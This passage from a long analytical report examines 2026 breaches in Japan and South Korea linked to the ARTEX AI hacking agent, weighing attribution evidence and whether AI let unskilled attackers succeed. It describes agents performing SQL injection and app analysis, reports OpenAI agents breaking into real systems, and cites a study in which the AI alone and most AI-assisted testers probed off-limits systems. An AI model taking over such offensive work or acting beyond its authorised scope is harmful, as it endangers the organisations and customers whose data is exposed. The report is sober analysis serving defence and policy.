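| Server 3 | Points and gifts, marketing | AI, with no tool named |
| Server 4 | Insurance, finance | AI, with no tool named |
| Server 5 | E-commerce, media, logistics | AI, with no tool named |
| Server 6 | E-commerce | AI, with no tool named |

The firm found one ARTEX server and six others that may have run ARTEX, a different tool or something the attackers had built themselves. The post could give the impression that all seven were ARTEX servers.

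The table only partly supports the idea of one server per industry, since gifts appear on the lists for three servers and e-commerce on the lists for two. All six servers mainly targeted Japan, which is unsurprising because the firm was looking for servers that fitted the pattern. Its search might have missed attackers with a broader range of targets. The firm acknowledged that its findings covered only what it could observe, and said it was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted other countries.

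Gifts and points may be prominent because thieves can turn them into money quickly. A thief can spend or exchange a digital gift code the same day, but has to find a buyer for stolen customer records. ITmedia's article of 8 October mentions a breach at a GMO subsidiary that had already led to points being fraudulently converted into cash. Cyber Security Cloud's attacker was also looking for points.

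The firm's account of carefully chosen industries seems to conflict with the Macnica researchers' account of attackers trying every site they could find. Both may describe the same behaviour. The Macnica researchers also thought that an attacker who succeeded at one site would search for others built with the same technology. Companies in the same business often buy similar software, so such a search could easily produce a list that included nine competitors. Dozens of these searches would look indiscriminate to someone counting breaches across the whole country.

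### The eight companies

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae also reported that eight of the Japanese companies it had confirmed as targets had announced data leaks in September or October. This figure is the only published evidence linking the servers to actual thefts, and it is weaker than it first appears.

The eight may not all be among the 20 companies that the ARTEX server targeted. The firm gave the total of eight after describing all seven servers, and 梅林 took it to cover every target confirmed during the investigation. Some or all of the eight may therefore have been targets of servers on which nobody has reported finding ARTEX.

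The total number of targets is also missing. So many Japanese companies were announcing leaks that autumn that any long list of targets would include some of them by chance. At a hypothetical rate of one in 20 comparable companies announcing a leak in those two months, a list of 20 targets would include about one of them, and a list of 160 would include about eight. Without the real figures, nobody outside the firm can tell how surprising the overlap is.

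Records matching the time of a theft to activity on one of the servers would settle the question for a given company. The firm may have such records, since it had studied forensic logs and shared its findings with law enforcement, but it published no such match.

Attackers appear to have used ARTEX against about 20 Japanese companies and probably breached some of them. The number breached is unknown.

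### The headlines

The second post's title says AI was the source of "many" of the recent break-ins, which goes further than the post's evidence. Eight companies would account for only about 1% of the reports that Japan's privacy regulator received in early October. The title is easier to defend if "many" refers to the servers the firm had examined, but someone who saw only the title would be unlikely to read it that way.

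梅林's headline for ITmedia was more careful. It said attackers had misused ARTEX in break-ins aimed at Japanese companies, and attributed this to the firm's investigation. EFE's headline about "the same AI" went beyond the post, which, as 梅林 pointed out, did not identify the language model behind the Japanese attacks.

The firm's post doesn't name the victims or indicate their size, so it doesn't support the claim that ARTEX breached Japan's largest companies. A company that prints cards or issues digital gift codes may have a few dozen employees. The thefts at well-known businesses such as Burger King and Yakiniku King happened during the same wave, but the post gives no reason to think these businesses were among the unnamed victims.

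The security firm has good reasons to withhold the victims' names. A company may still be repairing the weakness, and organisations would soon stop asking the firm for help if it exposed victims without their consent. But without the names, customers can't find out whether their own data was involved, and other researchers can't check the firm's conclusions against what the victims have disclosed.

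### JPCERT/CC's thousand servers

Four weeks later, a JPCERT/CC investigation found around 1,000 suspected attack servers that had been online since October, according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them, and most hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX.

After this, it was no longer plausible that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had found something rare, because a body with no security products to sell had found tools of this kind on hundreds of machines. But the servers appeared to be targeting websites worldwide, so the figure of 1,000 does not measure the attack on Japan. In its report, Kyodo did not link any of the servers to a breach at a named Japanese company or say whether they included the seven that GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had found.

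The share of servers with such platforms also depends on how the investigators searched, which the report does not explain. If JPCERT/CC searched for visible signs of known tools, such as ARTEX's control page, most of the servers it found would host known tools. The count would miss servers run by attackers who hid their control pages or wrote their own software.

On some publicly accessible servers, JPCERT/CC found programs for testing systems for vulnerabilities and tools for analysing the internal structure of smartphone apps. The investigators believed that attackers had studied apps and then tried to get in through the interfaces that the apps use. Macnica had described the same method on 7 October, using evidence from breached companies. Anyone can download a company's app and search it for keys without sending the company any suspicious requests. Evidence from the breached companies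 and evidence from the attack servers point to the same technique, but neither shows that ARTEX itself carried it out.

One server contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic. Kyodo took this to suggest that attackers had used AI to improve their hacking. The tool may have been Claude Code, which the attacker in the Korean case also used, but Kyodo did not name it. Even if it was, that would not show that a Claude model was used in the hacking. The attacker could have used the tool for ordinary programming work, such as writing a script or fixing the server's settings.

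## What a shared tool proves about the attacker

Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean banks and Japanese companies. Coverage of the two cases often moved from that fact to statements about who the attackers were, conflating four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Who makes it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers used the same tool | CrowdStrike for Korea, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae for Japan | ARTEX on an attack server in each case |
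| They used the same method | GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, as an inference | The tool, and targets concentrated in one country |
| One person or group attacked both countries | Nobody outright | Only the tool and the pattern of the campaigns |
| The Chinese state was involved | Neither firm | None |

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae came close to making the third claim. Its post attributes several of the Japanese thefts to one group but is vaguer about Korea. The sentence about separate campaigns, each with its own server, has no grammatical subject in Japanese, so it could mean that one attacker runs all the campaigns or that several attackers use similar methods.

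The summary of eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) calls the further servers "related", which fits the firm's claim that a single group was behind several Japanese thefts. But the post describes the servers as sharing only the use of AI and a focus on Japanese companies.

### From tool to method

Attacks by two unrelated people who run ARTEX will look alike, because the program takes every user through much the same cycle and a language model chooses many of the steps. Investigators have long used an intruder's habits, such as favourite commands, to help identify them, but when an agent picks the commands, some of those habits come from the software.

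Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes an earlier case of this problem in Latin America. Attackers used AI agents in two campaigns, one mainly against government bodies and the other against Brazilian financial firms. In both campaigns, they connected the agents to victims' internal networks through the same kind of tunnel and built their own tunnelling software. The campaigns also had four hacking tools in common. The researchers at first thought the campaigns might be related, but decided to track them separately after finding that one set of operators wrote in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. They did not rule out a connection. The Korean and Japanese cases have less in common than these two campaigns, based on what has been published.

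Attackers can also imitate one another deliberately. CrowdStrike's *AI vs. AI* reports that some have used generative AI to mimic the methods of known groups and confuse analysts. Nobody has reported signs of that in the ARTEX cases.

A shared tool is sometimes good evidence about who the attacker is. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes three North Korean groups that operate independently but share tools and infrastructure, which CrowdStrike takes as a sign of central coordination. That inference is reasonable when outsiders can't easily get the tools, though it points to a common sponsor rather than a single team.

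The word "group" is also imprecise. In JPCERT/CC's *Tempted to Classifying APT Actors* (2025), an analyst argued that Lazarus, a familiar name for North Korean hackers, now covers so many subgroups that the label no longer works. The people behind the Korean and Japanese attacks might belong to one group in a loose sense, for example by swapping tips in the same chat channel, without having planned an attack together.

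### The case for a single group

Supporters of a single group can point to the separate servers, the close timing and the similar targets.

Separate servers fit the theory of a single attacker about as well as the theory of several unconnected ones. A single attacker might well rent a new server for each campaign to keep them apart, and unconnected attackers would have separate servers anyway. Counting addresses doesn't help either, since the apparent single attacker that Cyber Security Cloud observed used hundreds of them.

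Attack servers found in the same investigation can also belong to different people. JPCERT/CC described three servers in its post of 15 October. One held apps made for users outside Japan and a script apparently meant to test whether a website could be tricked into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Another held Android apps and tools for reverse-engineering them. The third held web shells and traces of attempts to evade security software, and JPCERT/CC judged that this server had no direct connection with the Japanese wave. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found the six further servers by searching for a pattern, so some of those could also belong to unrelated people.

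The apparent overlap in timing is weak evidence that the Japanese and Korean attacks share an attacker. The Korean campaign ran from late September to early October, when Japanese companies were announcing one leak after another, but as Nawa warned, the dates of announcements are not the dates of attacks. Even if the attacks did coincide, one would expect unconnected people to try out a newly famous tool in the same few weeks. Autumn-27 had published ARTEX in July, and the tool drew attention by winning a Chinese contest for AI agents in September, according to 정 (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* ("ARTEX, apparently misused to hack Korean financial firms, is a Chinese AI security tool").

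The targets are not very similar. The Korean attacker went after financial firms. The Japanese servers mostly targeted businesses such as gift services, online shops and printers, and only one of the six further servers mainly targeted insurance and finance. The victims all had customer data behind a website or app, but most data thieves look for that.

A market in stolen passwords might explain some of the remaining overlap. Motoki Nishio, one of the specialists ＠IT interviewed, said that login credentials for nearly all the victim companies had gone on sale just before the breaches. If so, one seller's list could have led several buyers to the same kinds of company. Nishio's observation would be more informative if it included a comparison with companies that were not breached, since credentials for just as many of them may have been on sale.

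Anyone could download ARTEX until 8 October, which weakens all three arguments. How much it weakens them depends on how many attackers downloaded it.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, before anyone knows which tools were used, there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the same attacker ran a Korean campaign and a Japanese campaign. Investigators then find ARTEX in both.

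This calculation assumes that an attacker who used ARTEX in one campaign would certainly use it in the other. If the campaigns had different attackers, the chance that the second also used ARTEX is the fraction of comparable attackers who use it. A match is therefore 1 ÷ that fraction times as likely with one attacker as with two, and it multiplies the odds that the same attacker ran both campaigns by that factor.

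| Share of comparable attackers who use the tool | Factor | New odds | Chance of a common author |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| One in ten | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| One in a hundred | 100 | 100 to 9 | 92% |

The same discovery can therefore be almost useless as evidence or close to decisive. The result also depends on the initial probability. If that is 1% instead of 10%, even finding the rare tool raises it only to about 50%.

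The calculation also assumes that someone picked the two campaigns before checking their tools, but people are comparing them because both involved ARTEX. With 100 independent campaigns against Japan, there would be a 63% chance that at least one involved a tool used by only one attacker in a hundred, so a match with the Korean case would be unsurprising even for a rare tool.

### How common ARTEX was

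The large number of servers suggests that ARTEX was closer to the common tool in the example than to the rare one. JPCERT/CC found roughly 1,000 suspected attack servers, most of which hosted platforms such as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times. If these belonged to just 300 ARTEX users, and only one in a hundred comparable attackers used the tool, there would have to be 30,000 such attackers, which seems too many. Amazon also investigated several groups that used ARTEX, so the tool had more than one criminal user.

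But the servers had been online since October, and the tool was probably less common when the attacks happened. Only about a tenth of the ARTEX control pages in the web-crawl analysis had appeared before the code was taken down.

Attackers also had other options, such as Cairn. Trend Micro examined three attack infrastructures, which ranged from an agent system that handled the whole process to one where the only traces of AI were in how the tools were made.

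Nobody has measured what share of comparable attackers used ARTEX in September. Between a tenth and a half seems reasonable, though that is a guess. Starting from the illustrative 10%, this range gives an 18% to 53% chance that the same attacker ran both campaigns, before any reduction for how the two came to be compared. The shared tool raises the chance of a common attacker, but separate attackers are still more likely.

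The claim that one group committed several of the Japanese thefts is stronger, at least for companies targeted from the same server. Many people can run copies of one program, but usually only one person or team controls a server at any given time. The claim is weaker when it covers all seven servers.

### The Chinese state

At the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 8 October, a Reuters reporter asked about a stronger claim than the one CrowdStrike had published. CrowdStrike's conclusion concerned one unidentified attacker's language and motive. According to Wallstreetcn's *美公司指控中国个人和机构用AI工具攻击韩国金融机构，外交部回应* (2026), the reporter asked about CrowdStrike's accusation against Chinese individuals and "relevant institutions". China News Service's *美公司指控中国机构用AI攻击韩国金融机构 外交部回应* (2026) left out the individuals, which made it appear that CrowdStrike had accused only institutions.

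Yuasa, the Meiji University professor, told Sim and Teo that there was no evidence of direct state involvement and that the attackers wanted personal data to sell for quick gain. His field is governance, and he spoke three days before anyone reported ARTEX in Japan, so his opinion isn't enough on its own. CrowdStrike had read the Korean attacker's own sessions and still named no state, which is better evidence.

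The attacker's apparent interest in money also counts against state involvement. CrowdStrike's *Now Live*, which introduces the company's 2026 report on threats to the financial sector, describes groups linked to China as the greatest intelligence-collection threat to financial firms. But a spy agency that wanted bank records for intelligence would have little reason to look for buyers on Telegram.

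However, a financial motive does not rule out state involvement. The same CrowdStrike publication reports that PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, one of the North Korean groups, stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency. A hacker who does contract work for a government may also steal for private profit.

The case for state involvement is stronger in an attack on Taiwan. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the security company Dream Security recovered an archive in which the operators communicated in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. They had moved from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and then to the energy sector, an order that matches China's known intelligence priorities. Tenable still considered three explanations: a state operation, a contractor close to the state, and a false flag (an attack staged to incriminate someone else). It also noted that the attribution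 rested on one company's analysis.

The Korean case has the Chinese-language prompts but no such choice of targets, since a loan brokers' portal is of limited use to a government. VAPOR PANDA's later spying with ARTEX doesn't tie the thefts to a state either, because a free tool can appeal to both spies and thieves. State involvement in the Korean bank thefts is therefore unlikely. No public record shows the language or plans of the attackers who targeted the Japanese servers, but their interest in gifts and points looks like ordinary theft.

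### What Beijing, Seoul and Tokyo said

In response to the Reuters question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the specifics. She added that China opposes hacking, acts against it under the law, and is even more opposed to spreading false information for political purposes. She also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

The headline of 서울신문's *20대 중국계 해커” 분석에 中 “해킹 반대” 원론 입장* (2026) describes Mao's reply as a statement of principle, which is fair. Her remark about false information hinted at criticism of CrowdStrike without disputing any particular finding. She did not deny that the attacker might be in Guangdong or offer to look into it. Beijing could have given the same answer whether or not it knew anything about the attacks, so it is hardly evidence either way.

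President Lee's warning, as Sim and Teo quote it, was about amateurs using AI and did not accuse a foreign government. South Korea has practical reasons to be careful. If the suspect does live in Guangdong, Korean police will probably need Chinese help to question him, and a premature accusation against Beijing would make that help harder to get.

On 9 October, Masaaki Taira, who leads cybersecurity work for Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, called the attacks a "national cyberspace emergency". He was speaking for a party body, and the phrase described the severity of the attacks without identifying who was responsible. The government declined to discuss suspects even in the GMO Internet case, where the company's analysis pointed to North Korea.

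### Evidence that would link the two campaigns

Several kinds of evidence would be much more informative than a shared copy of ARTEX:

- The same account with an AI company, reseller or messaging service, used in both campaigns.
- The same secret key for logging in to servers or calling a language model. Thieves trade keys to AI services, so a private login key would be better evidence.
- Payments for both sets of servers from one card or cryptocurrency wallet. Hosting companies and police are best placed to find these.
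- One server used against both countries. The dates would have to fit, because hosting companies rent the same machine to one customer after another.
- Unpublished Korean and Japanese data in one private store. A store that appeared months later might belong to a broker who had bought from two thieves.

Finding the same modifications to ARTEX in the attacks would also help link them to one attacker. As 정 explains, users can change the agents' roles, tools and workflow, and two attackers are unlikely to make the same unusual changes independently. Investigators would first have to check that the changes did not come from a public fork.

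Neither CrowdStrike nor GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae has published a link of any of these kinds between the attacks in the two countries. Some of the information needed to compare them is already public. Coker gives the Korean attacker's Telegram name, and Bot Mutiny names the reseller that probably supplied access to DeepSeek, both from CrowdStrike's findings. JPCERT/CC listed three server addresses with its post of 15 October. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae gave its information to law enforcement, so the police may be able to make comparisons that outsiders can't.

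The Korean attacker's records are weak evidence that someone else attacked Japan. Press accounts of the records mention the Korean firms, a Telegram marketplace and a Chinese payment platform, but no Japanese company. CrowdStrike had good reason to report a Japanese target if it saw one. But a single attacker could have used separate machines for each country, leaving no trace of Japan on the two that held these records.

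## Whether AI made an unskilled attacker capable

On 6 October President Lee said it was now possible to use AI "to hack with ease even without specialized skills", as Smalley reported. The next day CrowdStrike published findings that seemed to bear him out. Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. The attacker in the Korean case lacked skill.
2. Breaking into the financial firms took skill.
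3. AI supplied it.
4. So AI lets people carry out attacks that were once beyond them, and more people will attack.

The fourth step extends the argument from one case to everybody, so it needs more support even if the first three are true. The second and third steps are also in tension, because if the firms' systems were very weak, an unskilled person could have got in with little help from AI.

### How unskilled the attacker was

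Adam Meyers, whose CrowdStrike team read the attacker's sessions, told Korean reporters on 8 October that the attacker's technical level was not high, according to 방. He called the attacker's capabilities "not terribly sophisticated" but effective in a Reuters dispatch that Claims Journal carried on 13 October. The open folders and the questions about where to sell stolen data fit that description.

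But the attacker was not a complete beginner. They ran two servers, got ARTEX working, used two other models through Claude Code and looked for flaws in a Telegram marketplace. Leaving folders open was careless, but skilled people can be careless too, as VAPOR PANDA's exposed files show.

CrowdStrike could not confirm who the attacker was, so nobody can check that person's training or past work. The remaining evidence is the attacker's sessions with the AI agent. These are a poor test of what the attacker could have done alone, because the agent did the work and an experienced security tester might have given it the same routine jobs. The attacker's response when the agent got stuck would be more revealing, but press accounts of the sessions don't describe that happening.

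"Relatively unskilled" is therefore a fair description, and it probably means an amateur with some practical knowledge. President Lee's phrase goes a little further.

The argument that AI made an unskilled attacker capable fails for Japan because nobody has published evidence that the attackers there lacked skill. Fukumori of GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae thought they were experienced.

### How hard the break-ins were

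In an interview with Moon on 20 October, Meyers said that AI had enabled the attacker to carry out the attacks, but that "no security and poor hygiene" had let them succeed. Hygiene means routine upkeep, such as installing updates and testing every system reachable from the internet.

Meyers can't have meant that the systems literally had no security, because the same interview describes an attacker who had to find vulnerabilities in websites and exploit them with SQL injection. If the systems had been completely unprotected, anyone could have accessed them, and the second premise would be false.

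Attackers automated SQL injection long before language models existed. A free program called SQLMap tests whether a web page is vulnerable and, if so, can extract data from the database behind it. Capable attackers still use it, including the operators of a campaign discovered in June, who used it against a Thai government system. Automated scanners that look for many kinds of flaw also predate language models.

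The user of these programs still has to decide which of a firm's many pages to test, separate real flaws from false alarms and work out why an attempt failed. Beginners tend to get stuck at those points, so the Korean break-ins probably took more skill than most amateurs have, but much less than an expert has.

### What the agent added

Moon asked Meyers what AI had enabled the attacker to do. "All of it," Meyers replied. He said the tools had found the vulnerabilities and carried out the SQL injection, work that used to require specialist knowledge.

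The answer is credible as a description of the technical work, because Meyers's team had the records. It is too strong if taken literally, because a person set the goals, ran the servers and looked for buyers. CrowdStrike told Reuters, more cautiously, that the attacker probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI.

Meyers had seemed to say the opposite on 8 October, when he told reporters that there was nothing really new about AI attacks and that agents only increased their speed and volume. The two statements are compatible because SQL injection, though long known to the security industry, may have been new to this attacker. An agent that performs an old technique lets people use it without having learned it.

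Without AI, the same person could have run a free scanner against Korean websites and tried to exploit the easiest weaknesses it found. That might well have led to one or two breaches, because some of the systems were so weak. A whole campaign against financial firms within a few weeks seems much less likely. Reading Korean pages would also have been an obstacle for a Chinese speaker.

So CrowdStrike's judgement is more convincing about the campaign as a whole than about any single breach.

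### Experiments with novices

A randomised trial that gives AI to some people and not others is a fairer test than one attacker's history. The research organisation RAND ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants to measure how much AI helped lower-skilled attackers.

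AI helped very little. In the trial reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), participants with AI generally struggled, almost never solved the harder challenges, and did not do significantly better than those without it. The trial was probably large enough to detect an effect that would turn novices into capable intruders, though a statistically insignificant result does not prove that AI had no effect.

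The same RAND researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The researchers concluded that, as of April 2026, AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

The two results differ largely because people attempted the challenges with AI's help in the trial, whereas the agent attempted them itself in the retest. This suggests that a novice gains more from an AI-driven attack, in which the agent does the job, than from an AI-assisted one, in which it gives advice. The retest is still indirect evidence about novices, since it measured what the agent could do. The challenges were also "capture the flag" puzzles, in which finding a hidden piece of text signals that the solver has finished, and an intruder in a bank's systems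 gets no such signal.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges. AI made experienced teams considerably more productive, but less-skilled teams had weaker results with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). If teams chose whether to use AI, some weak ones may have adopted it because they were already struggling. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI-assisted teams in Hack The Box's tests worked faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

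*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a computer science student with no hacking experience who attempted five tasks from an Austrian national contest with an AI agent and solved four. But the student co-wrote the paper and had about six years' experience of running and engineering computer systems. Few would-be criminals start with that background, although the attacker in the Korean case may have had a similar one.

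The models also improved quickly while researchers were studying them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones, which typically require ten years' experience, in 2025. AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded the trend. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled in the eight months between the end of RAND's trial and the attacks on the Korean banks.

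RAND's disappointing result was therefore probably out of date by September. But AISI's estimate covers the most capable models, and the attacker in the Korean case mainly used a cheap one.

### The attacker's model in professional hands

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 penetration testers, paired by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cheap model behind the Korean attacker's copy of ARTEX. Each tester had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same practice network. The researchers also ran the AI once without a human.

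| Result | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 testers | 13 of 20 testers | None |
| Testing of systems that were off limits | 2 of 20 testers | 15 of 20 testers | Yes |

On its own, the AI found about four times as many weaknesses as the average professional without AI, all of them in the part of the network that faced the internet. Many of the support systems breached in South Korea also have to accept outside connections. An attacker who can take customer data from such a system may not need to go deeper, so an agent could plausibly have done most of the technical work in the Korean case. This is good support for Meyers's "All of it".

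Getting deeper into the practice network depended much more on people. When one tester's AI reported that it had run out of ways in, the tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A novice could be as persistent as the first tester. But another participant knew from experience that one step was taking too long and told the AI to investigate, which a novice might not have thought to do.

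The study included no novices, and all but one person in each group of 20 had at least "established" practical experience, so it can't show how much AI would have helped someone without any. AI also didn't make everyone perform equally, since the highest individual score, 158, came from a tester working without it, compared with a best score of 135 with AI.

A novice could have afforded the AI. The researchers spent roughly $7.50 on AI for each tester who used it, or about 5% of the participants' fee.

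### Skilled attackers and runaway agents

The campaign in which attackers used SQLMap against a Thai government system is a useful comparison because they also used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The security firm Hunt.io found the campaign and describes it in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek*. The operators scanned more than 5,890 government systems across ten countries and broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, as well as two companies in Taiwan. The AI reworked failed attacks and built fake login pages.

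Hunt.io rated the operators' capabilities as "intermediate-to-advanced". If that is right, AI mainly let people who could already hack do more of it. Hunt.io compared the campaign with one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a China-linked group used Claude Code to automate intrusions on a large scale. Neither case supports the claim that AI made unskilled attackers capable.

But Hunt.io based its rating partly on custom attack code and the use of language models. Since the models helped write the attacks, some of the apparent skill may have come from the models. Investigators used to infer a good deal about an attacker from the quality of the code. This is becoming harder, because a good agent can make a novice look like an expert, and experts can seem less skilled than they are when they delegate routine work.

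OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australian officials said in September that OpenAI agents had hacked the country's Medicare database, according to Smalley. These incidents make the third premise more plausible, since the agents broke into real systems without a human hacker leading them. They are weaker evidence about what a thief can do, because OpenAI has far more computing power and stronger models than a thief would.

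### Three ways to lower the bar

People who say that AI "lowers the bar" may mean that an attacker needs less skill, can reach more targets, or can exploit a flaw sooner after finding it. The evidence from Japan and South Korea supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

| Effect | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Less skill needed | Fairly good evidence, from one attacker | No published evidence |
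| More targets for each attacker | One attacker went after several financial firms within weeks | About 20 companies on one server's target list, and thorough searches of many unrelated websites |
| Less time from flaw to attack | No published timings | Traffic from one apparent attacker, who moved from a login page to loyalty points in about 40 minutes |

The evidence for greater reach is the most consistent. Nobuo Miwa of the security firm S&J told Reuters that AI "doesn't get tired" and compared Japan's situation to carpet bombing. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that research released around Black Hat, a large security conference held in August, also indicated that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods.

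A sharp rise in breaches is poor evidence that novices have started attacking, because AI can also let existing attackers examine more sites. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one website in 50 has a flaw that a certain attacker can exploit. If the attacker examines ten sites a week by hand, they would breach about one every five weeks. With an AI agent that examines 500 sites a week, the same attacker could breach ten a week.

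Speed probably mattered least in the autumn breaches. As the security specialist Kawaguchi noted, the weaknesses had existed for months or years, so attackers had no need to hurry. Speed matters more just after a software maker announces a flaw, when attackers have to act before companies install the fix.

Each effect also calls for a different response. If AI makes attacks faster, companies should install updates faster. If it lets attackers reach more targets, companies can no longer count on being too small or obscure to attract attention. If it reduces the skill needed, police can expect more careless offenders, some of whom will leave their folders open.

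### Whether more people are attacking

Choi Kyoungjin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University near Seoul, told Reuters that ordinary users with malicious intent can ask a general-purpose model to look for vulnerabilities, and that it will do much of the work. Choi was describing what people can do, which doesn't show that many are doing it.

A data thief needs technical skill, but also has to sell the data and avoid arrest, and most people don't want to commit this kind of crime. The attacker in the Korean case still did not know where to sell the data after AI had solved the technical problems.

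Through the first half of 2026, there was little sign that many new attackers had appeared. South Korea recorded 20% more cyber incidents than a year earlier, but the number of server hacking cases fell. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh (2026) advised industry not to panic yet. Describing research he was due to present in June, he said cybercriminals were experimenting with AI tools but, as far as the researchers could tell, were getting no real benefit from them.

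Both findings predate ARTEX, so they don't rule out a change in the summer. They also fit RAND's results, in which people with AI assistance achieved little in late 2025 but agents did well a few months later.

Evidence from after the summer is thin. Meyers told 방 that CrowdStrike was tracking at least six attackers who used AI agents, and that it had found twice as many in the latest three months as in the three months before. Six is a small number, though, and CrowdStrike was presumably looking harder by then. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September that it was safe to assume all attackers were using AI in some way. If so, the increase may largely come from existing criminals adopting agents.

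AI has probably let some people carry out attacks they could not have managed before. The attacker in the Korean case is the best-documented example, and the number of others is unknown.

### Morii's objection

Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University who advises the city of Kobe on cyberattacks, thinks the focus on AI is misplaced. INTERNET Watch reported on 2 November that he believes AI was not the only cause of the recent leaks and would hardly be a major threat if organisations dealt properly with their vulnerabilities. The article's headline specifies known vulnerabilities.

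Morii is largely right about the autumn. JPCERT/CC found attackers in Japan scanning for known weaknesses, and Macnica's researchers had seen no case of AI discovering a new flaw in shared software. An agent that can't find a way in helps a novice no more than a scanner does. Meyers, who gives AI much more credit for the Korean attacks, agrees with Morii that basic security would have made a difference.

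Keeping every system in good order is difficult for a large company, which may have thousands of them and have forgotten about some. Companies had years to do this before AI agents arrived, and many did not. They often escaped harm because nobody had time to examine every neglected website. Agents have removed much of that protection, so AI is part of the reason the same neglect is now more dangerous.

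Some weaknesses, such as the site-specific mistakes Macnica's researchers described, are also not on any list of known vulnerabilities. In *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識* (roughly, "'It's safe because the API isn't public' no longer works"), 村上 (2026) warns that attackers can analyse a public app to reach the systems behind it. A company could install every available update and still be exposed in this way.

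The most serious challenge to Morii's view came a month later. AISI built a simulated company network, hardened it and deliberately planted no route in. Two OpenAI models broke into it on their own, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network, so the test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The models were also far more capable than the one the attacker in the Korean case mainly used. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of such models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

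Fixing known weaknesses is still the best first step, and it may often be enough against an amateur with a cheap model. It will protect companies less once amateurs can use models as capable as the two AISI tested.

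## South Korea's response

Before the autumn attacks began, South Korea's financial regulators had asked firms to fix known weaknesses. On 9 September 2026, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) told the security chiefs of 16 large firms to keep a full inventory of their systems and decide which security updates to install first, according to *금감원, AI 해킹 대비 부실 금융사 현장점검* (임, 2026). The FSS was also running a programme from July to November in which firms checked and corrected their own basic controls, including the management of public web servers. Firms that did this properly might receive lighter penalties after a minor incident, while those that made only a token effort would face severe penalties after a major breach.

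Shinhan Bank disclosed its breach three weeks later. The FSS had identified roughly the right problem but had relied on firms to check themselves. Regulators spent much of the autumn trying to make firms follow instructions they had already received.

### The first week of October

On Sunday 4 October, President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation and told officials to prepare countermeasures (Lee, 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). The Financial Services Commission (FSC) held an emergency meeting the same day with the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), trade associations, seven large firms and the police. It told firms to block outside access unless their work required it. It also warned that once it had shared the details of a breach, it would hold any firm that suffered a similar one strictly responsible (박, 2026, *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집*).

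In his statement of 6 October, the president pledged significant staff and money to limit the damage, but Smalley's account gives no amount. Han Seong-sook, who had joined his cabinet in 2025 as minister for small businesses, also warned that the breaches might involve ARTEX, according to *Han Seong-sook Warns Artex Linked to Seven Bank Breaches* (Reed, 2026). That article is a weak source and seems to give the wrong number of IP addresses.

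Also on 6 October, the financial authorities issued a consumer alert at the "caution" level and began a month of special measures against fraud. Jun (2026), in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*, describes what firms had to do:

- open a dedicated support channel for affected customers
- report any confirmed or suspected fraud to regulators immediately
- share suspicious information through an AI platform that also serves telecom companies and investigators, so that firms could suspend payments to or from suspect accounts
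- confirm that they had blocked the IP addresses linked to the attacks, and check the login and access controls on systems open to the internet.

The authorities told customers not to trust a caller just because the caller knew their income or borrowing limit, both of which were in the Shinhan data. Blocking the addresses was quick and easy, but it protects a firm only until the attacker rents new ones.

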